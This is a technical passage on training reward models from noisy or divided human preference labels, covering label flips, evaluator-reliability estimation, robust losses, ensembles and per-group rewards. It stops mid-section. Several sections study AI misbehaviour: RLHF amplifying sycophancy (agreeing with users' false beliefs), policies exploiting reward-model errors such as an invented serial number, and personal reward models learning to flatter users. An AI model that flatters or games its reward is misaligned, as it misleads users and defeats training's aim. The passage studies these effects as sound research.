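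Some labels for the less popular draft reflect real preferences rather than flips. If a population divides 80 to 20, a fifth of its labels favor that draft even if nobody makes a mistake. Without those labels, the reward model would learn a gap larger than the correct 1.39.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse both random flips and a second kind of noise, in which evaluators become less decisive. The second kind divides every reward gap by the same number, so it doesn't compress the large ones more. They prove that DPO and similar methods can still rank almost all new pairs correctly, provided that the flip rate satisfies

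$$e \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the training examples cluster in the model's internal representation. The $O$ hides a constant, so the formula does not give a usable limit for a particular dataset, but it does show how the limit changes with $N$ and $\gamma$. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks the required gap between the flip rate and 50% about eightfold, and loosely clustered examples need more labels to tolerate the same flip rate.

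The proof assumes a short training run and examples that fall into two separate clusters, each with one correct single-token answer. A choice between two boiler letters is much messier. The proof also covers only whether the model ranks each pair correctly. The policy's training depends on the size of the gap between the two scores, and flipped labels shrink that gap long before they reverse the ranking.

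### How noise leads to overoptimisation

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ drafts and the company keeps the one with the highest score. This favours good drafts, but also drafts that the reward model overrates.

Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. If scores were perfect, the best of 1,024 drafts would be about 3.25 standard deviations better than average. With the errors, the chosen draft is only about 2.3 standard deviations better, although its score is about 4.6 of the same units above average. Half the apparent gain comes from scoring error, but quality still rises as $n$ grows. Quality can fall only if the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring drafts, as with the invented serial number in the boiler letter.

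*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that label noise affects the trained system. It describes a simulator that replaces human evaluators with language models. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human evaluators 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (66%). Yet developing training methods with its labels led to qualitatively different results than using human labels, especially for overoptimisation, because GPT-4's labels lacked the variability of human ones.

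Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated evaluators by varying the model, the prompt format and the examples, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. With this noisier feedback, the simulator reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human labels, probably because a reward model trained on inconsistent labels makes more scoring errors for the policy to exploit. The researchers left the flips out when they compared finished models because uniform noise doesn't change the ranking, as the formula above predicts.

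A recent study examined how far a given number of labels can take a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2sM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among drafts, $K$ is the maximum Kullback-Leibler divergence allowed for the policy from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $s$ is the share of labelled drafts that are relevant to a new prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ drafts, so even perfect labels can only identify the best of those. The same limit applies with noisy labels, although noise can lower the gain a policy is guaranteed to reach.

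To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best gain in true quality closely followed a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.970 to 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). Sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of them, but the fit was still good, with an $R^2$ of 0.947 to 0.963. For the smallest reward model, a line in $\log M$ fitted the noisy results slightly better. A good fit means that the gain kept growing in the same pattern, but it doesn't measure how much smaller the gain was with noisy labels.

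As a rough estimate, if flipping a quarter of the labels is like losing three quarters of them, a company with 300,000 labels effectively has 75,000, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ in the formula falls by about 6%. With 600 labels, it falls by about 11%. The actual loss may be larger, since the fitted lines need not start from zero.

The study also recommends letting the drift budget grow with $\log M$, because a larger budget risks overoptimisation and a smaller one wastes labels. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the drift is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a company with a quarter as many useful labels should choose from about a quarter as many drafts.

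These results are a best case for noisy human feedback. All the labels came from one reward model whose scores also defined true quality, so the only errors were random and independent. The Bradley-Terry sampling mostly changed labels on close pairs, which does much less damage than flipping a third of all labels regardless of how clear the choice is.

### More labels, same mistake

The newspaper editors' reward gap in favour of the curt letter was +1.0, while the public's was −0.5. After 100 of the editors' labels on such pairs, the 95% interval for the learned gap runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. After 10,000 labels, it narrows to about 0.96 to 1.04 but is no closer to the public's −0.5.

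Optimisation can then turn a small shared bias into a large change in behaviour, as in the earlier example of a taste for length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $a$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing replies, and $m_0$ the same average over its corrections, with $\beta$ the price of drifting as before. After ideal training, the share that agrees is

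$$a' = \frac{a\,m_1}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose agreement always adds 0.2 to the reward, so that agreeing replies win 55% of comparisons with otherwise equal corrections. With $\beta = 0.1$, $m_1$ is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times $m_0$. A model that agrees with the false belief 10% of the time before training agrees 45% of the time afterward, and one that starts at 50% ends at 88%. A model that starts at zero stays there, because it has no agreeing replies for training to amplify.

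The same formula holds for any trait that some replies have and others lack.

#### When a bias gets amplified

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the labels by looking only at pairs with one agreeing reply and one correction. For each pair, they convert the share of evaluators who prefer the agreeing reply into log-odds, then average over all the pairs. If the average is positive, the reward model scores agreement higher on average, and weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

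The proof requires unlimited labels, a reward model that can fit them perfectly, and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the preferences don't follow that model, the average log-odds must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. In one example with four replies, the average log-odds is +0.32, but the fitted reward model scores corrections 0.07 higher.

Even when all these conditions hold, winning most comparisons is not enough. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are

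$$0.9\log\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09.$$

The rare, strong rejections outweigh the many narrow wins, so very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement.

Stronger optimisation reverses this. If half the starting model's replies agree, the share that agree rises to 57% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$, because the policy drops the dangerous replies and writes many more of the harmless ones. Stronger optimisation can also turn a rise in agreement into a fall. Suppose every agreeing reply earns a reward of 1, and corrections earn 0 except for one in a hundred that earns 3. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 70% at $\beta = 1$ but falls to 20% at $\beta = 1/3$, where the corrections that earn 3 make up most of the replies.

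A company therefore can't predict the result from the average reward alone. It needs to look at the highest-scoring replies under the value of $\beta$ it plans to use.

#### Evidence from public reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took general-knowledge questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-$n$ sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as $n$ grew, and reduced it on the rest.

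The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so whether optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on how often each kind of prompt comes up and how large the gaps in reward are. In the same study, a model trained with proximal policy optimization was more sycophantic than its starting model.

The 30–40% may reflect more than bias. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies and did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may have scored replies higher partly for an encouraging style. Also, 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts listed for the experiments come from a template in which the user suggests the *correct* answer. If the estimate includes those prompts, some of the preference for agreement is justified.

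The reward models were also small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), and nobody relabelled the replies to find out which ones people would prefer.

The bias could come from evaluators who find agreement supportive, or from evaluators who share the user's mistake. The second explanation led Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, as usually happens when a chatbot asks its users to choose between two answers. A company could test the conjecture by giving some of its users' prompts and replies to other people and comparing how often each group prefers agreement.

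### What published noise estimates count

Some published estimates of label noise are high. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab is an automatic checker that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that look unlikely.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
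|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, and SHP is a dataset of comparisons between Reddit replies. Im and Li cite two other studies that raise concerns about more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF. That figure is well below 39%, so the estimate seems to depend on what counts as noise.

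If 39% of HH-RLHF labels were random flips, an 80% preference would appear as about 57%, and detecting it would take roughly 20 times as many labels. If 48% were random flips, there would be almost nothing left to learn from the labels. But a flagged label is only one that disagrees with a model's prediction, which can happen for reasons other than a mistake.

The format of the data could explain much of the difference between the datasets. The three with low estimates have scores for individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won. Pan and colleagues train their reward models on individual responses. If they split each comparison into a "good" winner and a "bad" loser before running Cleanlab, it would have flagged many correct labels as errors.

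Suppose every comparison is correct, and a perfect checker flags any "good" label on a response in the bottom half of all responses and any "bad" label on one in the top half. In a random pair, both responses fall in the same half 50% of the time, and the checker then flags one of their two labels. It would therefore flag 25% of all labels even though the data contains no errors. If the two responses to a prompt are usually similar in quality, because some prompts are easier than others, the flagged share can approach 50%.

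Real disagreement can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a divided public, 60% of people choose the curt letter 88% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 12% of the time. A model that doesn't know who gave each label will predict the curt letter every time, and 42% of labels will contradict it. About five in six of those labels come from people who like warm letters. If the company deletes them as noise, it removes 88% of that group's labels and only 12% of the majority's. The remaining labels all favor the curt letter, so the public looks unanimous.

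A low estimate can also be misleading. If the checker's model learned from the five newspaper editors, it would pass the labels that follow their house style and flag the few in which an editor preferred the warm letter. Pan and colleagues treat the labels in their three datasets with few flags as mostly correct, then flip some of them to test a method for training on noisy data. This is reasonable for studying random flips, but a low flag rate is no evidence that the original evaluators represented anyone else.

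A company can find out what its flags mean by collecting new labels. It could show 200 flagged comparisons and 200 unflagged ones to five people each, drawn from the target population and not shown the original choice. At 50 cents a label, this would cost \$1,000. If nearly all five reject the original choice, it was probably an error, either a slip or a habit that the target population does not share. If they split three to two, the comparison is probably a close call or one on which people's preferences differ. If they mostly confirm the original choice, the checker was wrong to flag it. Only the first result is a good reason to correct or delete the label.

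## Training methods for unreliable or divided panels

A company that can't afford to relabel its doubtful comparisons can change how it trains on them. The right method depends on what is wrong with the labels. Treating every minority label as a mistake helps if evaluators misclick, but does harm if those labels reflect what part of the public wants. Most of these methods learn only from the panel's labels, so they can't correct for a taste the whole panel shares.

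### When some evaluators are more reliable than others

Suppose Ann prefers a warm letter to a curt one, while Ben and Cara prefer the curt one. The company knows that Ann agrees with most of the public 90% of the time, that Ben and Cara each agree with it 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If most of the public prefers the warm letter, the probability of these three votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If most prefer the curt one, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. The odds are therefore four to one in favour of the warm letter, even though two of the three evaluators chose the curt one.

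If an evaluator has reliability $\eta$, their vote adds $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ to the log-odds of the draft they support. If Ann's reliability is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6, her vote adds 2.20 and his adds 0.41, so it would take six people like Ben to outvote her.

Companies rarely know these reliabilities in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them together with the correct labels, using a general procedure called expectation-maximisation:

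1. Guess each evaluator's reliability, for example 80% for everyone.
2. For each item, use the current reliabilities to calculate the probability that each draft is the correct choice, as in the vote above.
3. Set each evaluator's reliability to the average probability that their labels were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, so the procedure converges, though not always on the best solution. The full Dawid-Skene model replaces each evaluator's single reliability value with a table giving the probability of each label for each possible correct answer. It can therefore capture an evaluator's habit of calling a tie whenever the choice is hard.

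### How two people can mark down a third

The procedure infers reliability from agreement, which is risky on a small panel. Suppose Ben and Cara work for the same newspaper and share its taste for curt letters, while Ann always chooses as most of the public would. All three agree on 70 of 100 items, and on the other 30 Ben and Cara make the same wrong choice. The true reliabilities are 100% for Ann and 70% for the other two. The company starts the calculation fairly close to these values:

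| Round | Ann's reliability | Ben's and Cara's reliability | Probability that Ann is right on a disputed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 91% | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 92% | 2% |
| 4 | 71% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The accuracy estimates settle at 70% for Ann and 100% for Ben and Cara. The model assumes independent errors, and two people who each erred independently on 30% of items would disagree with each other on 42% of them. Ben and Cara never disagree, so the model fits the data better when it treats them as always right. Having the same three people judge more items would only strengthen this wrong result. Adding two evaluators who judged like Ann would reverse it, because the procedure in effect favors the largest group of evaluators who judge alike.

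The company can guard against this by including some items whose correct answers it knows from outside the panel and holding those answers fixed in step 2.

#### How much overlap the estimate needs

If every item has only one label, the votes contain no information about agreement. Two evaluators are not enough either. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of items on which evaluators $i$ and $j$ agree, independent errors imply

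$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2\eta_i - 1)(2\eta_j - 1).$$

Two people who agree 74% of the time could have reliabilities of 90% and 80%, or of 100% and 74%. A third person who judges the same items supplies two more equations, which is enough to solve for all three reliabilities:

$$(2\eta_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

The analyst must also assume that most evaluators do better than chance, since reversing everyone's labels would leave the agreement rates unchanged.

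Estimating each evaluator's reliability from how often they agree requires at least three evaluators who overlap in pairs, and enough shared items. If each evaluator is right 85% of the time, one person's reliability can be estimated to within about 9 percentage points from 100 shared items, and to within about 21 points from 20. Weak evaluators need far more overlap. Two evaluators who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 52% of items, and even after 2,500 shared items that rate would be only two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

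On larger panels, each evaluator can share items with many others. In MultiPref, which has 227 evaluators and four labels per comparison, an average pair of evaluators has only two or three items in common. But the average evaluator judged about 184 items, each of which was also judged by three others.

### Reliability weighting in preference training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid the need for overlap by comparing each label with the preferences of the policy being trained. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's current rewards assign to the evaluator's choice. The probability that the label is correct is then

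$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

The training loss gives weight $w$ to the draft the evaluator chose and $1-w$ to the one they rejected. If an evaluator with 90% reliability makes a choice that the policy assigns a 20% probability, $w$ is 69%. If the policy assigns it only 5%, $w$ falls to 32%, and training pushes towards the draft the evaluator rejected. After each small batch of labels, the method moves each evaluator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average $w$ of their labels in that batch.

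Cao and colleagues used RE-PO to train two models on MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of the 227 evaluators. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO. The win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. With a different AI judge, the gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points.

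Much of the gain may come from discounting odd labels rather than from knowing who gave each one. On other data, labelled by AI systems, the researchers treated all the labels as the work of one evaluator, and RE-PO still raised the win rate by up to 7 points. A run on MultiPref with one reliability estimate shared by all evaluators would separate the two effects.

The 7-point gain also depended on starting every reliability at 90%. Starting at 55%, 75% or 99% gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points. The researchers used the best-scoring settings in their main results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would on a new task.

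#### An outsider on a panel of editors

RE-PO has its own version of Ann's problem. Suppose the policy has learned the newspaper editors' taste and gives the curt letter a 73% chance against the warm one. The company then adds Dana, a typical member of the public, who picks the curt letter 38% of the time. Her labels are too few to change the policy. On pairs of this kind, her estimated reliability settles where it reproduces her choices:

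$$0.73\,\eta + 0.27\,(1-\eta) = 0.38, \qquad \eta \approx 0.24.$$

The editors' reliability settles at 100%. When Dana picks the warm letter, $w$ is about 10%, so training counts her label mostly as a vote for the curt letter. Items where she and the editors agree would raise her score, but the company hired her for the items where they differ.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels. A generally good model can still have this problem if it has learned the panel's preferred style.

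#### Weighting by consensus

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) returns to the original Dawid-Skene approach and estimates reliability before training. The method fits a table for each evaluator, covering both possible choices and ties, and uses the most probable answer as the training label. It drops items whose most probable answer is a tie, then gives more weight to items on which reliable evaluators agree.

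The two stages can give conflicting results. In Ann's vote, a two-way version of the first stage gives the warm letter a probability of 80%. The second stage weights votes in proportion to reliability, so Ann has 43% of the weight and Ben and Cara together have 57%. It treats this as an almost even split and gives the item nearly the lowest possible weight. However, with the scaling the researchers list for their main results, an evenly split item still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one.

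On MultiPref, their method raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3%. Across two datasets, two models, three training algorithms and three measures, 15 of the 36 results improved significantly and four got worse. Ten of the 15 improvements came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. On one of the datasets, ordinary SimPO had cut the Llama model's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. The new method raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before training.

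The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its evaluators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a substitute for the evaluator's identity. They found differences between positions, which they argue capture some real differences in evaluators' behaviour. Still, more than half of the significant improvements came from this dataset, which again suggests that a method can help without much information about individual evaluators.

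Dropping contested items may be part of the reason. On MultiPref, the share of items classed as ties rose from 12% with simple voting to 29%. Removing the items evaluators felt least confident about helped less, with a win rate of 36.1%, so which items are removed seems to matter. But some of the discarded ties may be items on which the public is truly divided.

The researchers also found a group of MultiPref evaluators with estimated reliabilities below 40%, most of whom had labelled very few items. A company should not treat such a score as evidence of bad work. Instead, it can pull these estimates towards the panel average by adding some imaginary labels to each person's record. For example, someone who matched the consensus on one of three items has a raw reliability of 33%. Adding 20 imaginary items at the panel average of 80% raises it to 74%, and the imaginary items matter less as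 the person labels more real ones.

### Losses that tolerate random flips

If mistakes are spread evenly over the labels, a company can replace the logistic loss used in ordinary reward modelling with one that is robust to randomly flipped labels, without needing to know who made the mistakes.

Let $z$ be the reward of the chosen draft minus that of the rejected one. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. When a share $e$ of labels flip, the expected loss on a pair becomes

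$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK.$$

With the symmetric sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, label flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but they don't change which reward model is best as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The logistic loss lacks this property because its penalty for a contradicted label grows without limit. At $z = -5$ it is about 5, while the symmetric sigmoid loss never exceeds 1.

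Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, first compared the logistic and sigmoid losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66% with the logistic loss and 81% with the sigmoid loss. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two public preference datasets and had GPT-4o-mini judge its answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss raised the win rate from 79.6% to 82.1% on Anthropic's data and from 55.5% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback. With no labels flipped, it was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points, so the added flips account for less than half of its advantage at 40%.

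A noise-corrected loss takes a different route. It estimates what the ordinary loss would have been on clean labels:

$$\hat\ell(z) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(z) - e\,\ell(-z)}{1-2e}.$$

With a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss for each label is 1.5 times the loss for the evaluator's recorded choice, minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite choice. Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. But in the same experiments, the corrected version of DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even though it used the rate at which the researchers had flipped labels. One possible reason is that the correction makes training less stable, because its multipliers grow with the flip rate, reaching 3 and 2 at 40%. Another is that the datasets already contained an unknown number of errors.

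Both approaches go wrong when people really disagree. Suppose 80% of the public prefers the warm letter, 20% prefers the curt one, and nobody misclicks. If the company assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected loss leads to a preference of $(0.8-0.2)/(1-0.4) = 100\%$ for the warm letter, erasing the minority's preference. The sigmoid loss has a similar effect without assuming a flip rate, because it is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is as large as possible, whether the majority is 55% or 95%. Nishimori and colleagues state that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size.

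Their guarantee also assumes that every item has the same chance of a flipped label, although people mislabel pairs of similar drafts more often than pairs of very different ones. A house style violates the assumption more seriously because it affects the same kinds of item every time.

### Ensembles for uncertain rewards

A policy can exploit high scores that a reward model has given by mistake. One way to detect such scores is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and look for drafts on which they disagree. Suppose five models each give an honest boiler letter a score of 2. Four of them give a letter with an invented serial number a score of 3, and the fifth gives it −1. The letter with the invented number has the higher average, 2.2 to 2. The honest letter has the higher minimum score, 2 to −1, and the higher average minus half the variance, 2 to 0.92.

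Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the data in place of people, and the researchers flipped 25% of its labels. They trained five small reward models on these labels and used them to choose the best of up to 12,500 drafts. Averaging the scores did not prevent overoptimisation, and true quality still fell when the selection became strong enough. It did not fall with either of the more cautious rules.

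The ensembles improved the final score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, compared with about 30% when no labels were flipped. These percentages depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, so the absence of a decline is more informative. When the researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization, the cautious rules also needed a small drift penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

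All five models learned from the same labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In the notation used earlier for panel bias, the score from model $k$ is

$$r_k(x,y) = r_{\text{target}}(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_k(x,y).$$

The variance across the models depends only on the individual errors $e_k$. The shared bias $b$ adds the same amount to every model's score, so the models can give identical scores that favor the curt letter when the public prefers the warm one. The cautious rules would then add no penalty.

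A company could train each member of the ensemble on a different part of the panel. Training five models on one editor each would show where the editors disagree, but not which preferences they all learned at the same newspaper. Models trained on evaluators from different vendors or countries could show more. However, each model would train on less data. Coste and colleagues avoided splitting their data because doing so tends to make the individual models worse.

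### When people really disagree

As with the hybrid letter, a small gap between two rewards can reflect a mild preference that everyone shares or strong, opposite ones.

#### Predicting a spread of opinion

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a model to predict both the average reward $r$ of a draft and the standard deviation $s$ of people's rewards around it. If opinions follow a bell curve, the share of people who prefer draft $A$ is

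$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices between drafts cannot fix these numbers on their own, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the predictions unchanged.

The researchers solve this with two coarse ratings of each draft, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose these thresholds correspond to rewards of 0 and 1. If 70% of people call the curt letter acceptable and 40% call it good, its average reward is 0.67 and its spread is 1.29. If 90% call a hybrid letter acceptable but only 30% call it good, its average is 0.71 and its spread is 0.55. The hybrid would win only 51% of direct comparisons, but the ratings show that people largely agree about it and are divided about the curt letter.

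A cautious company could then rank drafts by a low point on the curve, such as the 25th percentile, instead of the average. A quarter of people would give the curt letter a reward below −0.19, and a quarter would give the hybrid letter a reward below 0.34, so the hybrid would rank higher. This protects people from letters they dislike, but those who love the curt style would get a letter they like less. In Fang and colleagues' tests, ranking by a lower point selected better answers, but another reward model judged the answers.

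Trained on MultiPref, a plain reward model reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. Predicting a spread without the extra ratings raised accuracy to 73.2%, and adding the ratings raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The gain was less clear on PPE-P, a test made of people's choices between chatbot answers. The plain model scored 59.3% on that test, and the version with ratings from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%. When trained on HelpSteer3 instead, the plain model scored 60.9% and the version with ratings scored 61.4%.

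The extra ratings came from language models and an existing reward model, not people. Part of the gain may be knowledge copied from those stronger systems, so a fair comparison would give the plain model the same information. A company could instead collect the ratings from its own evaluators, which would also show what share of real people find a draft unacceptable.

Evaluators can also be asked how much better one draft is than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" and learn from the data how large a reward gap each label represents. The models' predictions fall within one level of the label about 85% of the time. These labels record how strongly one person prefers a draft, not whether other people agree, and one evaluator's "slightly" may be another's "significantly".

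#### A reward for each group

A spread shows that people disagree but not who is on which side. To find that out, a company can group people by known traits or by the pattern of their choices, then train a separate reward model for each group. Demographic traits may separate tastes poorly, as the modest differences in Ali and colleagues' study suggest.

The alternating estimate described above can find groups from choices alone if the analyst estimates each evaluator's probability of belonging to each group instead of their reliability. In the earlier example, 60% of people choose the curt letter 88% of the time and 40% choose it 12% of the time. The odds are about 590 to 1 that an evaluator who picks the curt letter in four of five such pairs belongs to the first group. If the two groups were equally large and chose it 55% and 45% of the time, the odds would be only about 7 to 1 for someone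 who picked it in 30 of 50 pairs. Evaluators therefore need to label more pairs when the groups' tastes are more similar.

The company still has to decide how to use the separate rewards. In the earlier example of curt, warm and hybrid letters, people gave their favourite style a reward of 2, the opposite style −2 and the hybrid 0.5. If the assistant must write in one style for everyone, the hybrid is best for the worst-off group, which gets 0.5 instead of −2. If the assistant knows which group a user belongs to, it can write each user a letter in their favourite style, worth 2.

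Dividing a small panel of 12 evaluators into four equal groups also means that each reward is based on only three people. If preferences for length within a group still have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate for that group will typically be off by about 6. The company would then have four rewards, each overfitted to three people, instead of one overfitted to the whole panel.

A method such as PrefMoE selects among its reward models based on the item rather than the evaluator, so using several reward models does not by itself distinguish between evaluators.

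#### A reward for each person

Personal reward models combine what most people like with evidence about one user. In the length example, users pick the longer answer 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between users. If one user picks it in 14 of 20 comparisons, that 70% rate has a sampling error of about 11 points. The best simple estimate of the user's true rate is then about 59%, which gives 44% of the weight to the user's own labels and the rest to the population average. If the user had picked the longer answer in 140 of 200 comparisons, their labels would get 89% of the weight, and the estimate would be 68%.

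A company rarely has 200 comparisons from an ordinary user, so some methods use facts about the person instead. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with some success for people outside its training data. But a model that learns what one user likes can learn to flatter that user.

### Monitoring and paying evaluators

When evaluators are careless, better supervision may help more than a better loss function. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an evaluator who judges a share $\eta$ of items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The company wants to distinguish someone who is careful on every item from someone careful on only 80%.

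Comparing evaluators' labels with an expert's choices is a poor test of how careful they are when people legitimately disagree. Suppose the public and experts both split 70 to 30 on every pair. A careful evaluator then agrees with the expert on 58% of items, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. A standard test would need nearly 6,000 checked labels to tell them apart. Suppose the company instead repeats items, and the careful evaluator gives the same answer 95% of the time. The other evaluator does so 86% of the time, and about 70 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

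The expert is more likely to succeed with real data than in this example, because some pairs are clear. Even so, the researchers calculated that on three of four datasets, an ideal check by an expert who knows exactly how the public divides would need 100 to 500 labels per evaluator to reduce the error to a reasonable level. If an evaluator produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would be checking a large part of that work and might do better to hire the expert as an evaluator.

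The case for repeats depends on the assumption that careful people rarely change their answers, but Ghafouri and colleagues' examples of unsettled preferences suggest that this is not always true.

The study's results on pay are theoretical and compare a fixed bonus for passing a check with pay that rises steadily with the measured agreement rate. Under both schemes, the company loses something because it can't directly observe how carefully the labeling is done. Increasing the number of checked labels from 25 to 100 cuts that loss to about a quarter under steadily rising pay and to about two fifths with a fixed bonus. These figures are based on how fast the losses shrink in the model when there are many checks, so they are only a rough guide for numbers this small.

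Pay can also encourage the wrong habits. A bonus for answering repeated items consistently makes shortcuts more attractive, since an evaluator who always picks the shorter draft will give the same answer every time. A bonus for agreeing with colleagues rewards evaluators for guessing what the panel usually prefers. It is safer to tie any bonus to items with a clear right answer, mixed in with the others so that evaluators cannot recognise them.

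### Choosing a method

A company can find out which of these problems it has by running a pilot that collects several labels per item, repeats some items, and records who gave each label.

| Problem | Method | Data required | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators differ in reliability | Dawid-Skene estimate | Evaluator identities; at least three overlapping evaluators, with about 100 shared items each | Sides with the largest like-minded group |
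| The same, with one label per item | RE-PO | Evaluator identities; a well-aligned starting model | Discounts people whose taste differs from the policy's |
| Random flips at an unknown rate | Symmetric loss | Ordinary labels | Turns mild majorities into strong preferences |
| Random flips at a known rate | Noise-corrected loss | A sound estimate of the flip rate | Erases real minorities if the estimate is too high |
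| Uncertain reward scores | Ensemble with a cautious rule | Ordinary labels; computation for several reward models | Members trained on one panel share its bias |
| Opinion varies from draft to draft | Reward model that predicts a spread | Several labels per item; ratings of single drafts | Does not show who disagrees |
| Distinct groups | A reward for each group | Many evaluators in every group | Can overfit to each small group |
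| Individual tastes | A reward for each person | Labels from, or facts about, each user | Weak for new users; may learn to flatter |
| Careless work | Repeated items and performance pay | About 70 repeats per person to detect moderate carelessness | Rewards consistent shortcuts |

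## Using AI judges to extend a small panel

When human labels run out, a company can have a language model produce more. Usually, a few people label a small calibration set, and the company trains a model or adjusts its prompt until the model's choices match theirs. This model, the AI judge, then labels everything else. The five newspaper editors might label 500 pairs of letters and the judge another 100,000.

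### What the judge copies and what it adds

In the notation used earlier for panel bias, the judge's reward has three parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = r_{\text{target}}(x,y) + b(x,y) + j(x,y).$$

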